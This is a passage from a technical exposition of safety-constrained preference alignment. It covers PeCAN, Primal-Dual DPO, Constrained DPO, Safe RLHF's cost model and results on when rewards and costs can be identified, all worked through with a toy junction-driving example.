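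The two policies must also share a temperature, or the formula must correct for the difference. If someone trained π_c with β = 0.5 and π_r with β = 1, combining their uncorrected log-ratios with λ = 1 would have the effect of λ = 2, and the expected cost would be 0.305 instead of 0.888. Huang and colleagues give the corrected formula, which multiplies each log-ratio by the temperature used to train its policy, so one can use existing policies whose temperatures are known.

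Finding λ is harder because the missing 0.750 does not cancel there. Safety comparisons alone do not fix the cost's zero point. If the implicit costs were used in the dual function with the budget still at 0.888, the search would stop at λ ≈ 0.43 and give the policy whose true expected cost is 0.888 + 0.750 = 1.638.

### PeCAN

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the budget as an improvement on the reference policy. They require the expected cost to be at least a margin m below that of π_ref. Their paper uses a safety score, which is the cost with its sign reversed. Adding a constant to every cost in a state raises both expected costs equally, so it does not affect the margin. At the junction, the reference policy has an expected cost of 1.333, so a budget of 0.888 corresponds to a margin of 0.445.

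The reference policy's expected implicit cost is the average of 2.250, 0.250 and −0.750, or 0.583. It is also β times the KL divergence of π_ref from π_c, which follows directly from the definition of the implicit cost. Writing d for that divergence, the dual problem becomes

minimise over λ ≥ 0:  β E_s[ log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) · ( π_r(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) · ( π_c(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) )^λ ] + λ( βd − m ).

Every quantity in it apart from β and m comes from the probabilities of three policies. With m = 0.445, the solution is λ = 1.

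PeCAN (Preference-based Constrained Alignment via Dualization) turns this into an algorithm for language models:

1. Run DPO twice from π_ref, once on helpfulness comparisons and once on safety comparisons, to get π_r and π_c.
2. Sample responses from π_ref and record their log-probabilities under all three models. Use them to estimate d.
3. Solve the dual problem for λ on the same sample.
4. Score both responses in each pair of the preference dataset by β log(π_r/π_ref) + λβ log(π_c/π_ref), and draw an artificial preference between them from the Bradley-Terry model.
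5. Run DPO a third time from π_ref, on the artificial preferences.

The random draw in step 4 matters because DPO estimates the size of a score gap from how often the lower-scored response wins. At the junction with λ = 1, medium and slow should each win half of the comparisons between them, and fast should beat slow 26.9% of the time.

PeCAN keeps both the reward and the cost implicit. Only λ is an explicit number, and the user has to supply the margin in log-odds, the units of the safety scores. The algorithm trains three language models and has no independent check on the log-ratios. If π_c fits the safety comparisons poorly, the errors enter λ in step 3 and the artificial preferences in step 4. Huang and colleagues also describe MoCAN, a version that follows the same steps with explicit models, and they attribute PeCAN's slightly weaker results to inaccurate log-ratios.

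### Primal-Dual DPO

Du and colleagues do without the separate safety policy. They train π_r on the reward comparisons as before, and then fit the final policy directly to the safety comparisons. The obstacle is that the final policy's log-ratios contain r − λc, whereas the people who compared the responses for safety were judging c alone. To get around it, they solve for the cost:

c(s, a) = (1/λ) [ r(s, a) − β log( π_λ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) − β log Z_λ(s) ].

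The reward is also unknown, but β log(π_r/π_ref) can replace it, again up to a term that depends only on the state. The reference policy then cancels, which leaves

c(s, a) = (β/λ) log( π_r(a|s)/π_λ(a|s) ) + a term that depends only on s.

The implicit cost of an action thus measures how much less likely the action is under the final policy than under the reward-trained one. At the junction with λ = 1, log(π_r/π_λ) is 1.454 for fast, −0.546 for medium and −1.546 for slow. The gap is 2 between fast and medium and 1 between medium and slow, as expected.

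Putting this cost into the Bradley-Terry model for safety gives the loss. With a⁺ for the safer action and a⁻ for the more harmful one, it is

L = −E[ log σ( (β/λ) log( π_θ(a⁺|s)/π_r(a⁺|s) ) − (β/λ) log( π_θ(a⁻|s)/π_r(a⁻|s) ) ) ].

Du and colleagues write this loss in a longer form that keeps π_ref. The shorter form is the ordinary DPO loss on safety comparisons, with π_r as the reference policy and β/λ as the temperature. A larger λ means a lower temperature, so the policy moves further from π_r to account for the same safety judgements. Du and colleagues prove that, for a given λ, minimising their loss gives the same optimal solutions as fitting a reward model and a cost model and then maximising the Lagrangian.

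The loss requires a value for λ, and the theoretical version of the algorithm uses safety labels to find it. After training a policy with the current λ, it samples responses and collects several human safety labels for each. It assumes that people call a response with cost c unsafe with probability σ(c), so a response that nine in ten people call unsafe has a cost of log 9 ≈ 2.2. If the average estimated cost is over the budget of 0, the algorithm raises λ, and if it is under, the algorithm lowers λ. It keeps λ between 0 and twice the ceiling given earlier, then trains the next policy. This conversion from labels to costs is unreliable with few labels per response, because a unanimous verdict implies an infinite cost.

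Du and colleagues prove that enough rounds, labels and comparisons can make both the loss in objective and the excess over the budget arbitrarily small, if the comparisons cover the relevant responses well. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds, not necessarily the last one.

Collecting new labels in every round is expensive, and the language-model experiments do not follow this procedure. In one version, Du and colleagues fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 in advance. In the other, they start from the policy trained with λ = 2 and update λ using an existing cost model. The reward is implicit in both versions. The cost is implicit in the training loss, but the second version measures it with an explicit model to adjust λ to a budget.

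### Relabelling with explicit models

Constrained DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, also trains with the DPO loss, but it starts with explicit reward and cost models. For the current λ, it computes r − λc for both responses in every recorded pair, relabels the higher-scored one as preferred, and runs DPO on the new labels. It then samples four responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the trained policy, averages their scores from the cost model, and adjusts λ. After several rounds, it returns the policy with the highest reward among those within the budget.

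The log-ratios of the resulting policy should equal r − λc, up to a constant for each prompt. Liu and colleagues prove this for labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model. To save computation, their implementation instead always prefers the higher-scoring response, which the proof does not cover. At the junction, with unlimited data and training, this shortcut would produce a policy that always picks the top-scoring manoeuvre, which is fast for λ below 0.5, medium for λ between 0.5 and 1, and slow for λ above 1. As λ rises, the expected cost would jump from 3 to 1 to 0, and no λ would give 0.888 except at the ties, where λ is 0.5 or 1. Real training stops well before this limit, but the size of the log-ratios then depends as much on how far training has gone as on the scores.

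Huang and colleagues also object that the update lets λ become negative. With a budget of 2.5, the junction policy is already within the budget at λ = 0, but the update would continue to λ ≈ −0.25, where danger counts as a benefit and the policy uses up the whole budget. Setting negative values of λ to 0 prevents this.

### When decisions come in sequence

All of this treats a response or a manoeuvre as a single action. With several steps, the log-ratios of π_r are optimal advantages for the reward alone, and those of π_c are optimal advantages for safety alone. Each advantage includes the value of later steps, calculated as if the policy it comes from will also make the later decisions. The advantage for r − λc is calculated as if the combined policy will make them, so adding the two separate advantages does not give the combined one.

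The two-step drive shows how large the error can be. If the back street has a cost of 1 as well as its reward of 1, and λ = 1, the junction's value is 1.309 for a policy optimized only for reward and −0.750 for one optimized only for safety. These sum to 0.559. But the junction's value for the combined objective is −0.237, because no policy can get both the fast turn's reward and the slow turn's safety. The back street is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so the sum wrongly ranks the junction above it.

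| Policy | Probability of taking the main road |
|---|---|
| Trained on reward only | 0.577 |
| Trained on safety only | 0.562 |
| Product of the two, step by step | 0.636 |
| True optimum for r − c | 0.441 |

Both specialised policies favour the main road, so their product favours it more strongly, and yet the optimal policy favours the back street.

This problem appeared in robotics research on combining skills before it appeared in work on preference-based methods. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) proves that the average of two optimal Q-functions is at least as large as the optimal Q-function for the averaged reward, and bounds the gap by how much the two policies diverge in later states. The proof assumes weights that add up to 1, but the weights in r − λc are 1 and −λ, so the weighted sum of Q-functions can be too low as well as too high.

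An exact correction exists. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) derives a term to subtract from the weighted sum of Q-functions, for policies regularised by entropy without a reference policy. The same calculation with a reference policy gives, for the main road,

−β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s′) · ( π_r(a|s′)/π_ref(a|s′) ) · ( π_c(a|s′)/π_ref(a|s′) )^λ = 0.796,

where s′ is the junction, and 0.559 − 0.796 = −0.237 as required. The sum inside the logarithm is the factor that rescales the product of policies at the junction. In a single decision it cancels, because it is the same for every action. Here only one of the two routes leads to the junction, so it changes the choice between them. In a longer task, the correction at each step includes the corrections at all later steps, and computing it amounts to solving another reinforcement learning problem. *Utilizing Prior Solutions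 for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets up that problem explicitly, with the uncorrected combination as the reference policy.

Language models mostly avoid this difficulty if the method scores whole responses, because the summed log-ratios then match the total reward or cost up to a constant for the prompt, and these totals can be added together. In the two-step drive, the back street and the main road followed by a medium turn both have a total of r − c = 0, and the combined log-ratios sum to −0.299 for each. PeCAN doesn't need the correction because it applies its combined score to complete responses and then trains a new policy on the artificial preferences. Multiplying the probabilities of π_r and π_c token by token while generating text would require it. Similarly, Chittepu and colleagues note that with explicit models, their λ has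 an exact interpretation when a method ranks complete responses by r − λc, but is only a heuristic when the score guides each token choice.

The closed-form dual function is not valid when transitions are random, because reweighting complete trajectories by their total score also reweights the outcomes of chance. If the main road is blocked half the time and a blocked drive earns nothing, the road's true value to a reward-only policy is half of 1.309, or 0.654. The reweighting formula instead gives log(0.5 × 3.702 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.855, because it treats the car as able to influence whether the road is blocked. The dual function is still convex, and its slope is still the unused budget, but evaluating it at a new λ requires solving the sequential problem again, which the closed form avoided.

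## What comparisons and policies reveal about one hidden score

At the junction, the log-ratios of a trained policy matched the true rewards up to one constant. In longer tasks, many different reward functions can fit the same data, and more data does not always rule any of them out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which reward functions still fit each of several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of it.

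A source of data can be treated as a function that maps a reward function to the data that reward would produce. If two reward functions produce the same data, no learning method can use that data to tell them apart. A reward is identifiable up to a set of transformations if those transformations, and no others, leave the data unchanged. The theorems cover finite sets of states and actions, and they let the reward r(s, a, s′) depend on the next state s′. For comparisons, the theorems assume that people judge by return.

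### Comparing whole trajectories

Suppose people compare complete drives, each running from a possible starting state to the end. With unlimited answers, the share of people who prefer drive A to drive B gives the exact probability p, and inverting the logistic function gives the difference in return:

G(A) − G(B) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

Comparing every drive with one reference drive therefore yields all the returns up to a single unknown number, the return of the reference drive. But different step rewards can add up to the same returns. Take any function Φ of the state that is 0 where an episode ends, and change the reward to

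r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. The intermediate values of Φ cancel along a trajectory, as those of V* did earlier, so the return changes only by −Φ(s₀). If Φ equals k at every starting state, all returns fall by k and every comparison stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues prove that no other change is possible on the steps that a drive can reach. Suppose two reward functions give returns that differ by k on every complete drive. If several drives follow the same path to a state and then diverge, the difference over the whole drive is k for each of them, and the difference over the shared path is also the same. The difference over the remainder must therefore be the same whichever way the drive continues. It depends only on the state where the remainder begins, and that function of the state is Φ.

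The rewards for steps that no drive can reach can take any value, because no comparison involves those steps. A closed bridge that cuts off part of the map would create such steps. In symbols, r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) on every reachable transition, and r′ is arbitrary elsewhere.

If episodes never end, adding a constant c to the reward of every step is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect it. It is not potential shaping when episodes end after different numbers of steps, because the longer ones gain more. In the two-step drive, the back street and the main road followed by a medium turn both return 1. Adding 1 to every step raises these returns to 2 and 3, and the probability of preferring the back street drops from 0.5 to 0.269.

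When people compare only trajectories from the same starting state, Φ can take a different value at each starting state. This applies to language models because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The unknown constant for each prompt is the β log Z(s) term that cancelled in DPO.

### Which step carries the cost

Potential shaping can move cost from one step to another. Suppose γ = 1 and the car pulls up to the junction, then turns at medium speed, with each step costing 1. Setting Φ = 2 at the junction and 0 at the start changes the costs from (1, 1) to (3, −1).

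| Step | Original cost | Cost after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Pull up | 1 | 3 |
| Turn fast | 3 | 1 |
| Turn medium | 1 | −1 |
| Turn slow | 0 | −2 |

The three complete drives total 4, 2 and 1 in both columns. So under either column, people comparing the drive that ends in a medium turn with the one that ends in a fast turn will judge the medium one safer with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881. If the numbers were rewards, the difference between the columns would not matter for training a policy, because both have the same optimum.

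The original and shaped costs distribute danger differently across the steps. Suppose people see one clip of the car pulling up and another of the medium turn, and judge each clip by its own cost. With the original costs, they are equally likely to call either clip safer. With the shaped costs, they call the turn safer with probability σ(4) ≈ 0.982. An engineer deciding where to make the car slow down would focus on the approach if using the shaped costs, but would treat both steps alike if using the original ones.

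Requiring costs to be non-negative rules out the shaped column, because two of its entries would mean that a turn undoes earlier harm, but it still allows columns other than the original. For example, setting Φ = −1 at the junction gives a cost of 0 for pulling up and 2 for the medium turn, again with a total of 2. If the totals are known, Φ can take any value from −1 to 0, since a lower value would make the cost of pulling up negative and a higher one would make the cost of the slow turn negative. Φ would have to be 0 only if there were also a way of pulling up with a cost of 0. The requirement also leaves the constant k undetermined, since adding 5 to the first step of every drive keeps all costs non-negative and all comparisons unchanged.

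### Comparing fragments

Shorter clips can show which step incurs the cost. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between arbitrary fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Their proof compares a fragment of one step with a fragment of no steps, which is a lone state with a return of 0. The log-odds of preferring the step then equal its reward. At the junction, people would prefer a fast turn to the lone state with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881, so the turn's reward would have to be 2.

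This question seems hard to ask a person, since comparing a clip of a turn with a still frame may not measure the turn's reward at all. Without empty fragments, single-step clips still determine all the rewards up to one shared constant, because people can compare each step with the same reference step. Mixing one-step and two-step clips would also determine the constant, because adding c to every step's reward raises two-step returns by 2c but one-step returns by only c. However, preference experiments commonly use clips of equal length, and the paper leaves open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

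If people judge by regret instead, even comparisons of single-step clips cannot distinguish the two columns of the table, because potential shaping changes Q and V in a state by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. Comparisons then determine the optimal advantages, which contain no more information about the reward than the regularised optimal policy does.

### Why noise helps

As in DPO, we infer the sizes of reward differences from how inconsistently people choose. If everyone always chose the better manoeuvre, the data would show only that fast beats medium and medium beats slow, and rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 0) would produce identical answers. With Bradley-Terry noise, about 73% of people prefer fast to medium in the first case and about 99.99% in the second, so the two are easy to tell apart given enough answers.

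When outcomes are uncertain, choosing a policy requires knowing how far apart the rewards are, as well as their order. Suppose an attempt at the fast turn works half the time and otherwise ends as a slow turn. If the fast, medium and slow turns earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the attempt earns 1 on average, the same as a medium turn. If the fast turn earns 10 instead, the attempt averages 5 and is better than a medium turn. If the fast turn earns 1.2, the attempt averages 0.6 and is worse than a medium turn. The completed turns are ranked in the same order in all three cases.

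How much the order determines depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give two extreme examples for fragments. The first has a single state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the lesser action twice ties with taking the better one once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only their overall scale open. In the second, only one transition has a nonzero reward, and any positive value gives the same order. For whole trajectories, the paper shows that noiseless comparisons leave open everything that noisy ones do, and at least the scale as well, but it does not characterise exactly what they leave open.

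Choices between gambles can also reveal how much better one option is than another, even without noise. For example, people could choose between a guaranteed medium turn and an even chance of a fast or a slow one. The paper shows that consistent answers to all such questions determine the reward as well as noisy comparisons of whole trajectories do, except that they leave its scale unknown.

The result for noisy comparisons depends heavily on the form of the noise, so a wrong noise model can distort the recovered sizes. It also requires many answers for each pair. With only one answer per pair, there are no frequencies to invert, so a method must estimate them by pooling pairs it treats as similar.

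### What a regularised policy determines

An implicit method keeps a policy and not the comparisons, so the reward has to come from the policy's log-ratios. These equal the optimal advantages. Rearranging that equation shows that, for any function V that is 0 at the end of an episode, the policy π* is optimal for the reward

r_V(s, a) = β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ].

Setting V to the true value function V* gives the true reward, and setting V to 0 gives the implicit reward. We cannot tell from the policy which V is right.

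Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions have the same optimal entropy-regularised policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution over next states. The same holds for a KL penalty with a known π_ref, because the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a fixed term, β log π_ref, added to the reward.

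Redistribution over next states changes r(s, a, s′) while keeping its average:

E[ r′(s, a, s′) ] = E[ r(s, a, s′) ], with the average over s′.

If the main road is blocked half the time, a reward of 0 for taking it can become −1 when it is blocked and +1 when it is clear. The car chooses before it knows whether the road is blocked, so its policy stays the same.

These proofs assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot with continuous joint angles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to general state and action spaces, for tasks with a fixed number of steps T and no discounting. Adding a function h to the reward leaves the optimal policy's distribution over trajectories unchanged exactly when, with probability 1,

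hₜ(s, a) = ψₜ(s) − E[ ψₜ₊₁(s′) ],  with ψ_{T+1} = 0.

This is potential shaping with ψ = −Φ, averaged over the next state. The proof that h must have this form starts with the logarithm of the ratio between the two optimal policies. The policies agree, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which gives the equation for h, with ψ as the difference between the two optimal value functions. The phrase "with probability 1" allows the reward to change at, for example, one exact joint angle, which a trajectory almost surely never hits.

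Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also analyse how fast a reward estimate improves with more data when a method learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the data can identify every weight, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories.

### Where the two kinds of data differ

| Data | What they leave open |
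|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every start; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Regularised optimal policy | Potential shaping; redistribution over next states |
| All optimal actions, without regularisation | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

When transitions are deterministic and there is a single starting state, whole-trajectory comparisons and a regularised policy leave the same ambiguity about reachable rewards. When transitions are random, the comparisons are more informative than the policy. In the example where the main road is blocked half the time, applying the averaged form of potential shaping with Φ = 3 at the junction raises the reward for taking the main road from 0 to 1.5 and lowers the rewards for the three manoeuvres from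 (2, 1, 0) to (−1, −2, −3). The main road is still worth 0.654, so the optimal policy still takes it with probability 0.414.

The returns of individual drives do change. The return of a blocked drive rises from 0 to 1.5, while that of a drive with a fast turn falls from 2 to 0.5. The probability that people prefer the blocked drive to the fast one therefore rises from 0.119 to 0.731. Comparisons can detect the change because people can compare two outcomes of chance, which a policy never chooses between. Skalse and colleagues suggest in an appendix that policies and whole-trajectory comparisons are equally informative when rewards depend only on the current state and action, but this example shows that the claim can fail when transitions are random.

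A method that keeps only the policy therefore loses information that the comparisons may have contained. A Q-function preserves more information than a policy does. Skalse and colleagues prove that it determines the reward up to redistribution over next states, so it determines r(s, a) exactly if the transition probabilities are known. This supports Hejna and Sadigh's decision to learn Q and compute the reward from it.

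The loss is harmless for many purposes. Skalse and Abate show that all the reward functions compatible with a regularised policy rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. But potential shaping lowers every policy's expected total by the average of Φ over starting states, so a cost recovered from a policy can rank policies correctly without showing which are within budget.

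### What has to hold

Comparisons determine a reward only up to a positive factor unless the noise scale is known. Suppose the probability of preferring A to B is σ(κ(u(A) − u(B))), where κ measures how consistently people choose the better item. The Bradley-Terry formula used so far sets κ = 1. Someone with rewards of (2, 1, 0) and κ = 1 gives the same answers as someone with rewards of (1, 0.5, 0) and κ = 2. Policies have the same limitation, because doubling both r and β leaves the policy unchanged. The factor doesn't affect a single score's ordering of policies or its unregularised optimum, but it does affect how that score trades off against another.

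The comparisons must also be connected, which is a classical condition for Bradley-Terry estimates. They form a graph with a dot for each item and a line between any two items that people compare, and the graph is connected if a path links every pair of dots. Each line determines one difference in score, and differences add up along a path, so connected comparisons determine all the scores up to one constant. If people compare fast turns with medium turns, and slow turns with waiting, but never compare across these pairs, adding 10 to the scores of both slow turns and waiting changes no prediction for the comparisons they made. The proof for whole trajectories satisfies the condition by linking every trajectory to the same reference.

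When data are limited, the condition must be stronger. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must contain at least one item that someone chose over an item in the other group. Otherwise, the gap between the groups' scores has no finite best estimate, as with the fast and medium turns when everyone chose fast.

Coverage means that the data include the actions that matter. Suppose the car can also make a U-turn, which appears in none of the comparisons. A policy can give the U-turn any probability q below 1 and divide the rest among the other three manoeuvres in the ratio 0.665 : 0.245 : 0.090. Its DPO loss is the same for every q, so the U-turn's implicit reward depends on the starting point and the details of training rather than on anyone's judgement. Poor coverage is a particular concern for costs, because cautious demonstrations rarely include the most dangerous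 actions.

In theory, a regularised optimal policy has no such gap in the states it can reach, because it gives nonzero probability to every action that π_ref allows. Without regularisation, a policy that always turns fast shows only that fast is at least as good as the alternatives. The rewards for fast and the two alternatives could be (2, 1, 0) or (2, −50, 1.9).

The dynamics must be known and must stay the same. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a blocked main road from 50% to 90%. The optimal policy now takes the main road with probability 0.295 under the true rewards, but 0.582 under the altered rewards from the example above, which fitted the old policy perfectly. Skalse and Abate prove a stronger result for rewards that can depend on the next state. If the dynamics change in even one state, a reward that fits the old policy can be as far from the true one as their measure of distance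 allows. In the road example, this is possible because a reward of −x when the road is blocked and +x when it is clear averages 0 at the old odds but −0.8x at the new ones, and x can be any number.

Ordinary potential shaping does not cause this problem, because its terms cancel along every trajectory regardless of the transition probabilities. Rewards inferred from whole-trajectory comparisons can therefore remain valid when the dynamics change, provided that the new dynamics do not make previously unreachable transitions possible. Data from several environments can also help. For example, observing a regularised policy at both 50% and 90% blockage would distinguish the true rewards from the altered ones.

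The discount factor must also be right. The step rewards (1, 1) and (3, −1) have the same total when γ = 1, but their totals are 1.5 and 2.5 when γ = 0.5. People may not have a single discount factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better than exponential discounting, where the weight is γᵗ.

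In the paper's example, a gym membership costs 1 to buy, and is followed by a workout that costs 16 and then a benefit worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, which is better than staying at home (0) or buying the membership and then going home (−1). Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home, worth 0, is better. A fixed γ cannot produce this reversal because it shrinks the value of everything after the purchase by the same factor, so exercising beats going home at the outset only if it still does after the purchase. The paper reports that observing the behaviour of people who discount in this way is not, in general, enough to identify the policy that is optimal for them.

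## Telling reward and cost apart

The theorems so far concerned one hidden score. A policy trained under a budget depends on two, the reward and the cost, but still has only one log-ratio for each action. At the junction, with a budget of 0.888, the optimal policy turns fast, medium and slow with probabilities 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422. Its log-ratios give the combined score r − λc = (−1, 0, 0) plus a constant, but they don't determine how much of the −1 comes from the reward and how much from the cost.

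### One policy, many explanations

Three drivers with quite different values would all turn with these probabilities.

| Reward | Cost | Budget | Fast turns under the budget | Fast turns with no budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | 0.888 | 15.5% | 66.5% |
| (−1, 0, 0) | none | none | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| (5, 2, 0) | (6, 2, 0) | 1.777 | 15.5% | 94.6% |

Nobody could tell these drivers apart by watching them at the junction. They would only start to behave differently if someone lifted the budget.

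Absurd explanations also fit, because any cost function works if the reward is (−1, 0, 0) plus λ times that cost and the budget is the policy's expected cost. For example, an explanation in which only slow turns are dangerous fits with a cost of (0, 0, 1), a reward of (−1, 0, 1) and a budget of 0.422.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. For multi-step tasks with finitely many states and actions, Proposition 3.4 shows that the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained problem with reward r − λc, provided that some policy is strictly under budget and the regularisation is strictly convex, as a KL penalty is.

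The proof represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in these frequencies and the penalty is strictly convex, so the constrained problem and the Lagrangian problem each have only one solution. The constrained optimum also maximises the Lagrangian at the right λ, so the two solutions are the same.

Without strict convexity, the two problems can have different solutions. If the junction had no KL penalty, the best policy for a budget of 0.888 would turn medium 88.8% of the time and slow otherwise. The right multiplier is again 1, which gives both medium and slow a combined score of 0. A policy that always turns medium is therefore also optimal for the unconstrained problem, although its cost of 1 is over budget.

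Theorem 4.5 in the same paper describes every reward that fits a given policy when the costs are known. For one cost and a KL penalty, these rewards are

r(s, a) = β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ] + λc(s, a),

where V can be any function of the state. If the policy's expected cost equals the budget, λ can be any number from 0 upwards. If the expected cost is below the budget, λ must be 0, which leaves only the potential shaping of the previous section.

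So even someone who knows that the junction's costs are (3, 1, 0) can only narrow the rewards down to (3λ − 1, λ, 0) plus a constant. The true reward has λ = 1, but λ = 2 gives (5, 2, 0), which fits equally well. When a budget is the only limit on a driver, we cannot infer from their behaviour how strongly they would like to exceed it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with an expert who chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2 and may take the better one at most three-quarters of the time. The expert would take it 88% of the time without the limit. The limit changes the probabilities to 1/4 and 3/4, which suggest a reward gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of 2, but any larger gap would lead to the same behaviour.

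### Transfer to new roads and budgets

This ambiguity is harmless while the car stays at the same junction with the same budget, but an engineer usually wants to use the reward elsewhere. By Theorem 4.12, a reward recovered from demonstrations leads to the right policy under all slightly different dynamics and all budgets if and only if the data determine it up to a single constant. The theorem assumes known costs, strict feasibility, and a penalty, such as entropy or KL, that keeps every action's probability above zero.

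The proof shows that there are two sets of transition probabilities, both arbitrarily close to the original ones, such that only the true reward plus a constant gives the right policy under both. With more than one state and no restriction on the form of the reward, this condition always fails, because potential shaping leaves one free number per state.

Restricting the form of the reward can help separate it from the cost. Suppose an engineer knows the costs and also knows that the reward is proportional to time saved, so that it is 2w for fast, w for medium and 0 for slow, with w unknown. The policy implies that medium and slow have the same combined score, so w − λ = 0, and that fast scores one unit lower, so 2w − 3λ = −1. Therefore w = 1 and λ = 1. If the reward were proportional to the cost instead, we could recover only w − λ from the policy.

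Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this idea into a general test. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features. If no nonzero combination of the features equals a combination of the costs and potential shaping, the policy determines the reward exactly. Checking this condition requires knowing the costs and the transition probabilities.

They try it on a grid of 36 cells, with reward in two cells and two separate areas where a budget limits the agent's time. They learn rewards from an exact record of the expert's behaviour, so any error comes from the method, not a shortage of data. The class of rewards with a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells passes the test, but the class with a feature for every cell fails.

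| Method | Loss after removing the budgets |
|---|---|
| Uses the known costs, 20 features | less than 10⁻¹³ |
| Uses the known costs, 36 features | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the costs, 20 features | 0.29 |
| Ignores the costs, 36 features | 0.59 |

The loss is the per-step shortfall in the regularised objective, on a grid where a rewarded cell earns 0.5 per step. Ignoring the costs makes the learned reward include the expert's caution, which remains after the budgets are removed. Failing the test caused a much smaller loss here, but the experiment changed only the budgets, not the dynamics.

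Both theorems assume the cost function is known, but preference-based methods must infer it along with the reward. This requires data that bear on reward and cost separately, as well as a way to determine the zero point of the cost scale.

### Where zero lies

Suppose people compare the three turns for safety alone, and we have unlimited answers. Their choices determine the gaps of 2 and 1 between the costs, but costs of (8, 6, 5) would produce the same choices as (3, 1, 0). With the higher costs, a budget of 0.888 is impossible to meet, because even a car that always turns slowly has a cost of 5. If we instead subtracted 5 from the original costs, every policy would be within budget.

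Adding 5 to the budget as well would restore the original constraint, so only the difference between cost and budget matters. The difficulty arises when an engineer picks a budget on one scale and a model learns costs on another.

For a language model, the shift can also differ from prompt to prompt. Whether a policy meets a budget on the average cost depends only on the average shift, since the policy does not choose the prompts. Whether it meets the stricter rule that every response must be safe depends on the shift for each prompt.

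Dai and colleagues fix the zero point with safety labels. Write a_h for the more harmful response in a pair and a_s for the safer one, and let ℓ be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Their cost model minimises

L = −E[ log σ( c(s, a_h) − c(s, a_s) ) ] − E[ log σ( ℓ_h c(s, a_h) ) + log σ( ℓ_s c(s, a_s) ) ].

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the comparison. The second treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response, as Li and colleagues do for trajectories, and sets that response's cost to 0. Nobody has to write the borderline response, because only its cost enters the formula. An "unsafe" label pushes the labeled response's cost above 0, and a "safe" label pushes it below.

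At the junction, suppose people place the boundary at a cost of 0.888 and their labels have the same logistic noise as their comparisons. They will call fast turns unsafe 89% of the time, medium turns 53% and slow turns 29%. The log-odds of an unsafe label are then 2.112, 0.112 and −0.888, which are the true costs minus 0.888, so the budget on this scale is 0.

However, the boundary between safe and unsafe single actions is a lenient limit on average cost. The policy that exactly meets this limit takes actions that people label unsafe 48% of the time, because its safer actions offset its more dangerous ones. Dai and colleagues therefore add an adjustable number d to the expected cost and require the total to be at most 0, so a larger d makes harmful responses rarer. The boundary can be learned from labels, but someone still has to choose d, which sets how far below the boundary the average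 cost must be.

The loss also assumes that the same costs explain both the comparisons and the labels. If people label more consistently than they compare, wider gaps in cost fit the labels better than they fit the comparisons, and the fitted costs are a compromise between the two. Over three rounds of training, the cost models matched 74% to 76% of held-out safety comparisons and 85% to 96% of held-out labels.

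Comparisons still add information that labels alone do not. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only to predict safety labels, the language model's harmlessness improved much less. Without any labels, their method has no signal for adjusting λ and uses a fixed weight between reward and cost.

PeCAN uses a safety margin below the reference policy's expected cost. This margin needs no labels, because shifts in the cost cancel. For the same reason, an error that affects the estimated scores of all responses to a prompt equally has no effect. Huang and colleagues prove that the losses in the objective and in the safety margin are bounded by the error in the estimated score difference between two responses to the same prompt.

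The weakness of a margin is that it is measured relative to π_ref. If the reference policy turned fast 90% of the time and medium otherwise, its expected cost would be 2.8, and a margin of 0.445 would still allow an expected cost of 2.355. If it turned slow 95% of the time, medium 4% and fast 1%, its expected cost would be 0.07, and no policy could lower that by 0.445. Safety labels on a sample of the reference policy's actions would show whether the margin is too loose or impossible to meet, but they require the extra annotation that the margin was meant to avoid.

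### Separate questions

The simplest way to tell reward and cost apart is to ask people about each one separately, as Safe RLHF and PeCAN require. This only works if people can judge one while ignoring the other.

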